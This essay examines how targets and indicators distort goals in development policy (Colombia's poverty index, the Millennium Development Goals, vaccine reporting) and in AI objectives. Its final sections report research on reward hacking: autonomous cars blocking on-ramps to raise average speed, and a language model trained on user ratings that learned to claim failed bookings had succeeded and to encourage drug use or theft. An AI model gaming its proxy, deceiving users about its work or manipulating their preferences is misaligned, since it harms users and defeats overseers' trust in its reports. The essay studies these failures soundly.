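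Colombia's multidimensional poverty rate fell to 9.9 per cent in 2025, the first single-digit figure in the series. Colombia Reports' *Multidimensional poverty in Colombia drops 1.6 points to 9.9%* (2026) gives a rate of 29.7 per cent for 2010, which matches the 19.8-point fall that DANE reports. The 30.4 per cent in the older documents is probably the 2010 figure before revision. The rate has therefore fallen by two thirds in fifteen years, under several governments.

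It is much less clear how much the targets contributed. No comparable country without a roundtable serves as a control. In the older figures, poverty fell by about 2.2 points a year from 2008 to 2010 and by 1.7 points a year from 2010 to 2012, so the decline didn't speed up when the dashboard arrived. The dashboard may have helped it continue, but these figures aren't enough to tell.

A lower poverty rate also doesn't show what kind of help people received. In 2025 the average poor person in Colombia was deprived in 40.4 per cent of the weighted indicators, not far above the poverty cutoff of 33.3 per cent. Gaining health insurance would by itself lower that person's score to 30.4 per cent, and they would no longer count as poor. In Bogotá the headcount fell from 5.4 to 2.2 per cent that year. El País' *La pobreza multidimensional en Colombia baja a 9,9% en 2025* (2026) credits progress in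 education, employment and housing. But according to the city's Observatorio Fiscal, informal work stayed at about 51 per cent and long-term unemployment rose from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent, while the share of households without health insurance fell from 8.4 to 5.3 per cent. Insurance may explain much of the drop in poverty, though the newly insured households may not be the ones that left poverty.

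Insurance is valuable, but it doesn't guarantee that people see a doctor. Barriers to care rose from 1.8 to 2.9 per cent nationally in 2024, and El País reports that this was the only one of the fifteen indicators to get worse that year. The number of people who went without formal care for a health problem that didn't need hospital treatment rose from 399,000 to 682,000. About three quarters of them treated themselves or used home remedies. Meanwhile, the headcount fell from 12.1 to 11.5 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant.

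Alkire's side can fairly cite this episode. A target on insurance alone, or on the headcount alone, would have hidden the trouble in the clinics. Because DANE publishes all fifteen indicators, a newspaper and an economist at the Universidad de los Andes could point to it. But publishing indicators separately protects people only if someone in authority treats a decline in one as a failure even when the total improves. MPPN, by contrast, describes it as a strength of Colombia's system that ministries ahead of their goals could make up for those that fell behind.

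### From ministries to AI systems

AI companies more often optimize engagement than income, and engagement is an even worse target. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen cite a three-week experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues gave people chatbots that differed in how flattering they were. People with the more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with their face-to-face contacts and more likely to return to the chatbot. Rewarding return visits would therefore have pushed a company's system toward flattery despite this harm, whereas even a crude measure of users' relationships would have pushed it away from flattery.

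The most cautious proposal is IEEE 7010, an engineering professional body's recommended practice for assessing how autonomous systems affect wellbeing. *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (Havrda and Rakova, 2020) describes a process much like Colombia's. Developers consult the people a system will affect, build a dashboard of objective and subjective indicators, collect data and use the results to improve the system. In the paper's example, a company makes an assistant that suggests games and stories to parents. The company consults nurseries, regulators and parents because the product might reduce the time parents spend with their children. Havrda and Rakova think metrics are inherently prone to gaming, so they want indicators to be one tool among several, with stakeholders regularly revising them. Used this way, the indicators are mainly for developers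 to monitor. But IEEE 7010 is also meant to provide data for systems to use in their own "programming and functioning", which brings the indicators closer to being targets.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, May 2026), which has contributors from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI systems should be safe and also actively support human and ecological flourishing. It says that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, and that a system can satisfy every safety rule and still flatter or distract its users. The paper calls flourishing "a technical target" but warns against maximizing wellbeing as a single objective, because a system could then impose its designers' idea of a good life. It argues that users and communities should decide what a system pursues on their behalf. This is a good answer to paternalism, but it brings back the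 problem of adaptive preferences.

### Return on Flourishing

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, published in August, supply the formula that Positive Alignment leaves open. They divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and combine the six into a weighted sum, F, with weights that add up to 1. The return on flourishing of a project is the change in F divided by the resources invested. For an AI system they propose the objective

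R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is whatever the system maximizes today, such as profit, engagement or output, and α and β are the weights on each part. They expect β to approach 1 as advanced AI makes goods abundant. The formula doesn't determine what happens to α. If α stays large, a system could still increase R by raising engagement at the expense of F.

F is also not quite a measure of capabilities. Its definition includes agency and the capacity to live a life one has reason to value, which is close to Sen's language. But many of the suggested measures record functionings or feelings, including self-rated happiness and life satisfaction, and capability theorists distrust this kind of contentment.

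Surveys of flourishing are slow and expensive, so Ruan and colleagues add indicators that an organisation can track in real time. They suggest records of health-care use, workforce analytics, indices of civic participation and environmental monitoring. These resemble the enrolment counts that Colombia's planners used between surveys. Such indicators can be ambiguous. Ruan and colleagues note that greater use of support services may mean people are doing worse or that help has become easier to get.

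Five conditions should ordinarily hold before anyone approves or expands an AI project:

1. The total return on flourishing is positive compared with what would have happened without the project.
2. No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
3. No group that the project substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result survives other reasonable weights, measures, time periods and assumptions about cause.
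5. The project does at least as well as the feasible alternatives.

The condition about what would have happened otherwise is stricter than the paper's own formula, which subtracts flourishing before the project from flourishing afterwards. The stricter version is right, as Colombia shows, because a before-and-after comparison from 2008 would include several years of progress on insurance made before the roundtable.

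Ruan and colleagues illustrate the five conditions with an imaginary company that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but the workers lose autonomy, financial security and contact with their teams. By ordinary business measures, this would be a success, but under the five conditions the company would have to redesign the work and test it again. So far nobody has tried the framework in a real workplace, and its weights have no empirical basis.

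The paper is less consistent about AI systems themselves. Ruan and colleagues propose "embedding flourishing directly into AI objective functions", but they also insist that the return on flourishing is not "a ready-made universal reward function". The proposal could be a long-term aim and the caveat a warning about the present, since they list faster and better measurement among the work still to do. But better measurement would not be enough, because the formula for R contains no thresholds, protected groups or comparison with alternatives. People apply these safeguards when they approve a project, but a system trained to maximize R would learn only from the sum.

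### Whether floors prevent hidden losses

In a weighted sum, a gain in one dimension can hide a loss in another. Suppose all six dimensions have equal weights and start at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A project raises financial wellbeing to 0.9 and lowers relational wellbeing to 0.35. The weighted sum, F, rises from 0.600 to 0.608, so the project looks like a small success.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, a test of AI models' answers, deals with this by taking a geometric mean, as the HDI does. Ruan and colleagues report that it covers seven dimensions and that the first 28 models tested were particularly weak on faith, character and meaning. In the example, a geometric mean would fall from 0.600 to 0.587, revealing the loss. But if the project also raised physical wellbeing to 0.9, the geometric mean would rise to 0.628 even though relationships stayed at 0.35. A model could also score well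 on its answers without improving anyone's life.

A floor of 0.5 on every dimension would block both versions of the project, however large the other gains, so floors do partly answer the objection. They could also be part of the objective, with the system maximizing R only among actions that keep each dimension above its floor. But the system could still trade away wellbeing above a floor. Relational wellbeing could drop from 0.9 to 0.55 without breaching the floor, and only a separate limit on losses, such as the one for affected groups, could prevent that.

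A floor on a whole dimension also can't detect a loss in one indicator that is offset by a gain in another. Colombia's index has two health indicators with equal weights. In rural areas in 2025, the share of households without health insurance fell from 4.4 to 3.8 per cent, while the share facing barriers to care rose from 2.8 to 3.4 per cent. DANE found both changes statistically significant. The average of the two was 3.6 per cent in both years, so a floor on health as a whole would have missed the increase in barriers to care. A floor on each indicator could have caught it, provided that the index measured access to care as well as insurance.

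## The case that targets separate indicators from freedom

A floor can only protect something that somebody measures. Critics of development targets argue that choosing what to measure already narrows a goal, and that officials working towards the number gradually lose sight of the rest of the goal. Their main example is the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), eight goals the United Nations set for 2015 and later replaced with the Sustainable Development Goals.

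### From a reporting format to a plan

In 2000, world leaders adopted the Millennium Declaration, which committed them to freedom and equality as well as to reducing poverty. A year later the UN published the MDGs to "harmonize reporting" on the declaration. The list grew to 21 targets and 60 indicators. By 2005 the indicators had become targets, and the Secretary-General wanted countries to change their poverty strategies to reach the goals in time.

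*The Power of Numbers* (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein, 2013) collects eleven case studies of the consequences of the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs). Governments had agreed on much broader programmes at UN conferences in the 1990s and were still carrying them out when the MDGs began.

| Agreed in the 1990s | What the MDGs counted |
|---|---|
| Good teaching, adult literacy, early childhood and secondary education | Primary schooling |
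| A 13-point programme for women's equality | Parity in schooling, with some figures on jobs and political participation |
| Sexual and reproductive health and rights | Deaths in childbirth |
| Support for small farmers, safety nets, women's empowerment | Calories and children's weight |
| Jobs, governance and the environment in cities | Slum housing and sanitation |

According to Fukuda-Parr and her co-authors, indicators influence people in two ways. They set standards that others can use to reward or punish people, which is the familiar incentive problem. They also have a "knowledge effect", in which they redefine the concept they were supposed to reflect. Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms don't cover this effect, because they describe a metric drifting away from a fixed goal, whereas the knowledge effect moves people's idea of the goal towards the metric. For example, an official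 who has come to think that gender equality means equal numbers of girls and boys in school will see no gap between the indicator and the goal.

The narrowing affected freedom most directly in reproductive health. Fukuda-Parr writes in ECDPM's *MDG Strengths as Weaknesses* that framing the objective as a medical goal displaced concerns of choice and dignity. A health service can prevent deaths in childbirth without giving women any more say over whether and when to have children. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues also mention evidence of a rise in coercive population control, but say only that it could possibly be connected to the MDGs.

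Political freedom disappeared from the list. The declaration had promised inclusive political processes and free media, but the UN accepted only targets with agreed indicators and "robust" data. According to the case study on water and sanitation, governments may lack data on a subject because they have neglected it, so requiring data can leave out people whom governments have already neglected.

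The evidence is stronger on what the goals left out than on what effect the omissions had. Agriculture's share of the aid that donors assigned to particular sectors fell from 7 per cent in 1995–2000 to 5 per cent in 2007–2011, which the critics cite as a sign that the hunger target achieved little, but aid to agriculture rose from $2.8 billion to $4.6 billion a year. The case studies also mainly cover global debates and funding, so they can't show what a particular ministry would have done without the MDGs. Some narrowing might have happened anyway, since the goals drew on an earlier list by the donor countries.

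### The price of a year of life

The MDGs kept their indicators separate, whereas a composite index adds them up. Ravallion (2011) argues in *Mashup Indices of Development* that this hides choices few readers would accept if they saw them. He calls an index a "mashup" when its producer can pick the components and weights with little guidance from theory, and he counts both the HDI and the MPI as mashups.

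His best-known example concerns the HDI. When UNDP switched to the geometric mean in 2010, the new formula put the value of an extra year of life expectancy at about $0.50 of income per person in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. The reason is easy to see from the formula. The education index cancels out, and for small changes:

value of one more year ≈ income × ln(income / minimum income) / (life expectancy − 20)

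Zimbabwe's recorded income was then barely above the formula's minimum, so the logarithm was close to zero, and so was the value the formula gave to an extra year of life. Taken literally, the HDI implied that Zimbabwe should reject a health programme that would add a year to life expectancy if it cost more than 0.3 per cent of national income. Zimbabwe was an extreme case, and Benin's figure today is hundreds of times higher.

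Members of the HDI team replied that no government is likely to treat the index as its only objective, and that the low figures merely reflect the smaller weight the index gives each extra dollar as incomes rise. Ravallion answered that the trade-off is part of the index whether or not anyone maximizes it, and that the weight on longevity matters too. The team's first defence holds only while governments also consider other information.

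The MPI contains a similar trade-off. Avoiding a child's death has the same weight as ending three material deprivations together: a dirt floor, cooking with wood, and the lack of basic possessions such as a phone or a bicycle. Ravallion doubts that anyone would defend this openly.

Weights that look unimportant can also matter once money depends on them. The World Bank scores poor countries' policies and institutions and uses an index of these scores to share out cheap loans. A 1 per cent rise in the index increases a country's loans per head by about 5 per cent. Ravallion compared the Bank's index, which gives extra weight to governance, with an equally weighted version. Although the two have a correlation of 0.96, the extra weight on governance raised the allocation by at least 20 per cent for 16 of 77 countries and cut it by at least 20 per cent for 15.

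Ravallion also tells of a cabinet minister whose president ordered him to improve the country's rank in the World Bank's Doing Business Index. The minister picked the key indicators and passed a few simple legal changes. The rank rose markedly, though the minister admitted that the reforms were unlikely to do much for the country's development. This is only an anecdote, but it is a clear example of real legal changes that apparently did not improve the conditions firms faced.

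Ravallion would rather monitor the indicators separately, on what he calls a dashboard. This makes the trade-offs visible, but the MDGs were also a dashboard, and Fukuda-Parr and her colleagues found that the MDGs still narrowed policy. Publishing the components separately therefore answers only part of the criticism. How much remains depends on how closely each component tracks the capability it is meant to measure.

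### Schooling without learning

Years of schooling are a proxy for the ability to read, calculate and use what one has learned. Few governments seem to pad their enrolment records for the sake of the HDI, but the records become less reliable when money depends on them. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) compared official statistics in African countries with independent household surveys. Official enrolment diverged from the surveys after governments replaced school fees with a grant for each pupil. Schools both reported their pupil numbers and received the grants, so the ministries were among those misled. According to Quartz's *The infrastructure Africa really needs is better data reporting*, official figures overstated enrolment in 15 of the 21 countries that Sandefur and Glassman examined.

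Even an accurate register doesn't show that anyone is learning. The economist Lant Pritchett made this point in the subtitle of a 2013 book, *Schooling Ain't Learning*. The World Bank now tries to correct for the difference with learning-adjusted years of schooling:

learning-adjusted years = expected years × (average test score / 625)

The Bank treats 625 as an advanced score, so a country with 12 expected years and an average score of 375 gets 12 × 375/625 = 7.2 adjusted years. The adjusted figure is a much better indicator than enrolment, and a ministry that improves its teaching gets credit for it. But the adjustment only reduces the reward for padding. If the country's schools register enough invented pupils to add a year of expected schooling, the adjusted figure still rises by 0.6 years, because invented pupils don't sit tests and so don't lower the average score.

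### Practice with and without an AI tutor

Test scores also have problems as indicators when pupils get help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that gave AI tutors to nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised on their own, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards final grades, and independent graders marked the work.

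The experiment changed only the practice period. Some classes used textbooks and notes, as usual. Others used GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group used GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints but not the answer. Teachers supplied it with the correct solutions and common mistakes. The scores below are out of 100, and each tutor's score is the average for classes without AI plus that tutor's estimated effect.

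| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Compared with no AI, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and left exam scores about the same. Practice scores were therefore almost useless as a measure of learning here. A system rewarded for practice scores would have chosen GPT Tutor if both versions were available, which would have done no harm. If only GPT Base were available, the system would have given it to every class, even though it reduced learning.

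Bastani and colleagues think the main cause was that pupils used GPT Base as a crutch. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it the same question, GPT Base was correct only 51 per cent of the time, but its errors don't seem to explain most of the loss. Pupils also misjudged the effect, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the problem. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

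Later research has found the same pattern outside controlled trials, though less conclusively. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that used 30 months of data on 26,811 secondary students in China. After the students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with a commercial learning platform and links generative AI to less time spent on maths problems and less learning from them. It had not yet passed peer review when FutureEd reported on it. Neither the working paper nor *Faster Completion, Less Learning* is based on random assignment of AI, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cautions that the experiments it reviews don't by themselves establish a durable loss of skill.

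Other experiments point the opposite way:

- *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that one study session raised test scores by about one standard deviation, and that access to AI added roughly a quarter of that gain. A smaller advantage remained a week later.
- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI tutor with ordinary revision for GCSE science, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils offered the tutor scored 13.95 marks on average, against 11.39 for the rest. But 31 per cent of those who took the first test never took the second, and more of them dropped out of the comparison group.
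- *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the learning platform Eedi, tested their own tutor on 165 British pupils. After tutoring that included the AI, pupils solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent after help from human tutors alone.

These results make it hard to argue that AI tutoring generally harms learning. But the practice score is still an unreliable measure of learning, because good and bad tutors can both raise it. To find out which kind it has bought, a school would have to test pupils after taking the tutor away.

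### Twenty dollars for each reported child

A common health indicator is the share of children who have had three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. It is a proxy for a child's chance to survive and grow up healthy. GAVI, an alliance that funds vaccines in poor countries, began paying governments $20 for each additional child they reported as immunized.

Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, checked official reports against household surveys. University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008) gives the worldwide figures for the period since GAVI's launch in 1999:

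| | At GAVI's launch | 2006 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official reports | 81% | 90% | 9 points |
| Surveys | 69% | 74% | 4.9 points |

Only a little more than half of the reported rise appears in the surveys. Official reports were already 12 points above the surveys when GAVI began, and the gap grew to 16 points by 2006, so the payments were not the only problem. According to elEconomista, two thirds of the countries studied under the scheme over-reported, with especially wide gaps in Guinea, Liberia, Mali, Niger, Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Stephen Lim said the researchers did not know exactly why the two kinds of data differed so much.

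Sandefur and Glassman's work makes it more likely that the payments were partly responsible. According to the Center for Global Development's summary, the policy led to a 5 per cent overestimate of coverage across 41 African countries. That is large enough to mislead a donor but much too small to explain the whole difference between reports and surveys. Governments misinformed their donors about coverage, as schools had misinformed governments about enrolment, and in both cases the people who supplied the numbers also received the money.

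The main risk with vaccination targets is false reporting, because a child who really gets the three doses is usually protected. The choice of which vaccine to measure can still narrow health policy, as Fukuda-Parr and colleagues note about the MDG on child mortality. Measles immunization was one of its three indicators, although measles caused only about 4 per cent of deaths among children under five. That share is low partly because vaccination works, but a government could still have met the measles indicator in full and made little progress against the causes of most child deaths.

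### Votes and comments

Turnout is a convenient indicator of political participation because election officials already count voters. The corresponding capability is a real chance to influence public decisions, which requires alternatives to choose from. Soviet authorities regularly reported turnout above 99 per cent in elections with one candidate on each ballot. Even if the figures had been accurate, they would not have measured voters' political freedom.

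Compulsory voting is a harder case. Australia fines people who fail to vote without a good reason, and about nine in ten registered voters take part in national elections. That turnout includes some people who would rather have stayed at home. It also includes people who find it easier to use a right they already had, because a state that requires voting has a strong reason to provide polling stations and postal ballots.

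Officials also count comments on proposed rules and signatures on petitions, and software can produce these in bulk. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One college student had used software to submit over 7 million under invented names. Repeated wording can reveal such campaigns, but language models can now phrase each comment differently.

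A resident who writes poorly, or in a second language, may use an AI system to express her view about a bus route. The system works as a conversion factor because it turns her formal right to comment into one she can use. Another system might draft letters for people who have never heard of the bus route and ask them only to click. The council would receive the same number of letters, and perhaps better ones, without learning what residents think.

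Some critics of the MDGs would supplement counts with legal guarantees. One proposal, from the case studies, is a deadline for putting specific legal protections into effect. In politics, one such protection could be the right of opposition parties to appear on the ballot, which would at least distinguish Australia from the Soviet Union. But indicators based on laws can also be gamed, as when Ravallion's minister improved his country's rank by changing laws that had little effect in practice.

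### Free hours and discretionary time

The imaginary district's fourth indicator, weekly free hours, stands for control over one's own time, though it also rises when people lose their jobs.

In a lecture described in the Parliament of Australia's *Who's really time poor*, the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that the major time-use studies mislead policymakers. *Discretionary Time* (Goodin, Rice and colleagues, 2008) develops his alternative, which counts the hours left over after the "necessities of life", however people spend them. For paid work, the necessary time is how long someone must work to stay out of poverty.

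Suppose a lawyer earns $80 an hour and a cleaner earns $10. Both work 50 hours a week. Each also needs 20 hours for housework and 70 for sleep, meals and washing, which leaves each of them 28 free hours out of the week's 168. If the poverty line is $400 a week, the lawyer could reach it by working 5 hours, while the cleaner would have to work 40.

| | Free time | Discretionary time |
|---|---|---|
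| Lawyer | 28 hours | 73 hours |
| Cleaner | 28 hours | 38 hours |

The lawyer is busy largely by choice. Goodin, Rice and colleagues (2002), in *The Time Pressure Illusion*, likewise argue that people spend much of their working and household time doing more than is strictly necessary. Eriksson, Rice and Goodin, in *Temporal aspects of life satisfaction*, found that satisfaction depends on both how much spare time people have and how much control they have over it.

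Discretionary time comes closer to measuring a capability than any of the other indicators here, because it describes what a person could do. A rise in low wages increases it even if the cleaner keeps working 50 hours. If she loses her job, her free time rises from 28 to 78 hours, but her discretionary time, calculated at her old wage, stays at 38. The indicator therefore avoids showing a false gain, but it misses the loss she suffers because no employer is now offering her the 40 hours of work she needs.

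Some decisions about what counts as necessary are also moral ones. The interviewer in Carnegie Council's *PER Episode 6 Transcript* asks whether raising a child is a choice in the same sense as renting an expensive apartment. If analysts treat childcare as optional, a single parent appears to have plenty of time. If discretionary time became a target, a government could raise the measured amount by lowering the poverty line. At a line of $300 a week, the cleaner would gain 10 hours of measured discretionary time without any change in her life.

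### Where the gains were real

Defenders of targets can accept most of this evidence and still point out that many lives improved. Fukuda-Parr and her colleagues themselves credit the MDGs with drawing attention to poverty, and report important progress in child survival, primary enrolment and access to water, though the poorest often gained less. Annual aid for HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases grew from about $0.4 billion in 1995–2000 to $5.7 billion in 2007–2011. It is unclear how much of this the goals caused. According to the case study on HIV, activists had already built much of the movement and then used the MDGs to strengthen it.

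Immunization is the best-measured example of a real gain, and the evidence comes from the same surveys that exposed the over-reporting. Households, who were not paid for their answers, reported that coverage rose from 69 to 74 per cent. With roughly 130 million babies born each year, about six million more children a year received all three doses. The surveys also show improvement before GAVI existed, so the payments can't account for all of the gain. But false reporting did not cancel it. If the worldwide ratio of surveyed to reported gains had applied in the countries that GAVI paid, the alliance would have spent about $37 for each additional child instead of $20, which many donors would consider a good price.

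The surveys could show this because the people who collected the data had nothing to gain from a high figure. Lim and colleagues therefore called for "independent and contestable monitoring" wherever donors pay for results. The exam in Turkey had the same advantage over the practice score, since pupils took it without the tutor and independent graders marked it.

Independent measurement would not have helped with Soviet turnout or the free time of the newly unemployed, because those figures could already be accurate. Vaccination also works as a target because few steps separate the dose from the benefit. The child doesn't have to do anything with the vaccine, and an infant has no choice about immunization that the target could override. A school place is worth much less without a good teacher and a safe road to school. Toilets and bank accounts, which India has supplied to poor households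 by the million, help only if people can and want to use them. Votes and free hours differ even more from vaccines, because their value depends on the person having been able to choose otherwise. An official or an AI system told to raise turnout or free time can therefore meet the target by removing that choice.

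## The case that a strong optimizer makes the problem worse

A ministry usually tries a few ways to raise an indicator, most of them borrowed from other governments, and its officials can often tell when one is absurd. Many AI alignment researchers believe that an indicator that serves people well under these conditions may still fail once a more capable system pursues it. Such a system can consider far more options, including some that no official has tried. If these researchers are right, Colombia's fairly good record with targets is only weak evidence of what an AI system would do with the same targets.

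### The attributes nobody counts

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, treat the problem as one of omission. A designer cares about several attributes of the world but can put only some of them into a machine's objective. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- People always prefer more of each attribute.
- Resources are limited and every attribute uses some, so beyond a certain point a gain in one requires a loss in another.
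- Each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall.
- The machine's score depends only on the true values of the counted attributes, and the machine keeps going until the score is as high as possible.

Their example is a company that recommends content. It counts advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, but leaves out the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. The same formulas can describe the imaginary district. Schooling, survival, political participation and free time each have a value on a common scale that starts at 0, and residents' welfare is the sum of the four values. Limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100, so each extra unit of anything uses more resources than the last. The system's score adds only schooling and survival, leaving out participation and free time.

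| | Schooling | Survival | Participation | Free time | Score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Resources shifted | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest possible score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the score and welfare both rise by 4, because the district has spare resources. An evaluation at that point would show the target working perfectly, and a ministry with limited powers might never go further. A stronger optimizer keeps raising the score by taking resources from participation and free time. The last step raises the score by 1.3 but lowers welfare by 4.7, leaving welfare below its starting level.

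Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every uncounted attribute ends at its minimum. They admit that this isn't surprising and may not even be bad. It becomes very bad under two further conditions. The first is, roughly, that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit for the resources it takes. The second is that at least one uncounted attribute has a low enough minimum. For any level of welfare, there is a minimum low enough to guarantee that welfare ends up below that level.

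Counting a third attribute would help in the district. If the system also counted participation, only free time would fall to 0, the other three attributes would settle at about 5.8 each, and welfare would be 17.3 instead of 14.1. Counting all four would raise welfare to 20, the most the district can achieve.

But this improvement depends on welfare being a sum. If welfare were the geometric mean of the four attributes, which is how the HDI combines its dimensions, a single attribute at zero would make welfare zero, and the district would be no better off with three counted attributes than with two. The improvement also depends on the third indicator being accurate. If the system counts turnout and can easily raise it with fines, participation remains uncounted in practice.

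A legal minimum may protect welfare better than adding another indicator would. Suppose the law guaranteed regular elections and limited the working week, so that neither participation nor free time could fall below 3. The system would have to stop at the third row of the table, where welfare is 18.8, even though its score still ignored both attributes.

For social policy, the model's most doubtful assumption is that attributes only compete with each other. Parents with free time can help their children with homework, and residents who vote can press for better clinics. If the system needs parents' time to raise schooling, it has a reason to leave them some free time. The model also assumes that the system can move resources wherever it likes. A system that only advises can't do this, and one that allocates resources can do it only within its budget.

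### Errors in the score

Even an indicator of the right attribute contains errors, and their effect under a wide search depends on how they are distributed. If a score is the true value plus an independent normal error with the same variance as the true value, then on average half of an extreme score is real, however extreme it is, as with the exam results of the district's top schools. A wider search therefore finds programmes that score higher and are also better on average.

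Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous. An error has a heavy tail if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially as the value grows. Suppose most programmes have exact records, but one in 1,000 has a fault that adds at least 100 points to its score, and one in 100,000 has a fault that adds at least 1,000. The table compares this with normally distributed errors when the system picks the highest-scoring programme. The true values in both cases and the normal errors have a standard deviation of 10 points.

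| | Best of 100 programmes | Best of 1,000,000 programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal errors: score | 35 | 69 |
| Normal errors: real part | 18 | 34 |
| Rare large faults: score | 25, nine times in ten | Thousands |
| Rare large faults: real part | 25, nine times in ten | About 0 |

A ministry comparing 100 programmes would prefer the indicator with rare faults, because it is usually exact. Among a million programmes, about a thousand will have faulty records, and a system that compares them all will pick the one with the largest fault. That programme is, on average, no better than one picked at random.

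Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value does, then the average true value of everything that scores above a threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. In this outcome, which they call catastrophic, optimization produces no average gain in true value, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model it can cause large losses.

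It is unclear how common such errors are. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a chatbot's answers, and found that the models' scores seemed to have light tails. Most social indicators also have an upper limit. Turnout can't exceed 100 per cent, and a week has only 168 hours. A bounded score rules out the catastrophic case in the strict sense, but it wouldn't help much in the example if the limit were above the best accurate score, because the faulty programmes would all tie for first place.

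Light tails aren't enough either, because errors are rarely independent of what is being measured. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the errors are normally distributed and average zero, but they occur only in middling cases. If the district's middling schools keep careless records while its best and worst schools keep exact ones, a hard enough search for high scores will pick a middling school. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why reward models with apparently light tails still failed under heavy optimization in earlier experiments.

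### Indicators that fit the records

Officials usually choose an indicator because it has correlated with what they care about. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this kind of correlation. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true goal under a "base policy", meaning the behaviour its designers already know. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimizes the proxy and achieves less of the true goal than the base policy did. Under an earlier definition, a proxy was unhackable only if it was the true goal on a different scale, a standard hardly any social indicator could meet.

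One experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues used a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars help regulate many more human drivers. The true goal was to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. The two correlate well when everyone drives normally. When the researchers trained the cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moved freely, while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. By the true measure, the result was about 25 times worse than under the base policy.

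More data on ordinary driving would not have exposed the flaw, because people rarely stop on an on-ramp for good. Similarly, a system that allocates housing could raise the district's average years of schooling by giving less-schooled families homes outside the district. Records from other districts might still show a strong correlation between average schooling and what residents can do, because few governments have tried to raise the average this way.

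### Changing the people who answer

A system can also raise its score by changing the people it serves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first exposure and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, its total returns to zero after the second exposure and is positive from the third onward.

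Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him if he starts out sceptical, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it would give the system a reason to keep him one. In the district, the same remedy would commit the system to whatever residents had learned to settle for before it arrived, which is the problem of adaptive preferences again.

Shortening the system's planning horizon also helps only in part. A system that looks one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, but it does have an incentive to show people clickbait, because the reward is immediate and the loss of trust comes later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the goal when preferences can change. Every one either permitted influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer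 it to doing nothing, so in Bob's case the system can only do nothing.

Capability indicators avoid some of this, since persuasion can't make a dead resident count as alive. Free hours are more exposed because they usually come from interviews, as does Bhutan's indicator of whether people intend to vote. The proposed return on flourishing even includes life satisfaction. Turnout falls between these because the votes are real, but a system could frighten people into casting them.

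Carroll's examples show that a system can have an incentive to influence people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training actually produces such behaviour. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. When users described a temptation such as drugs or theft, it learned to encourage them.

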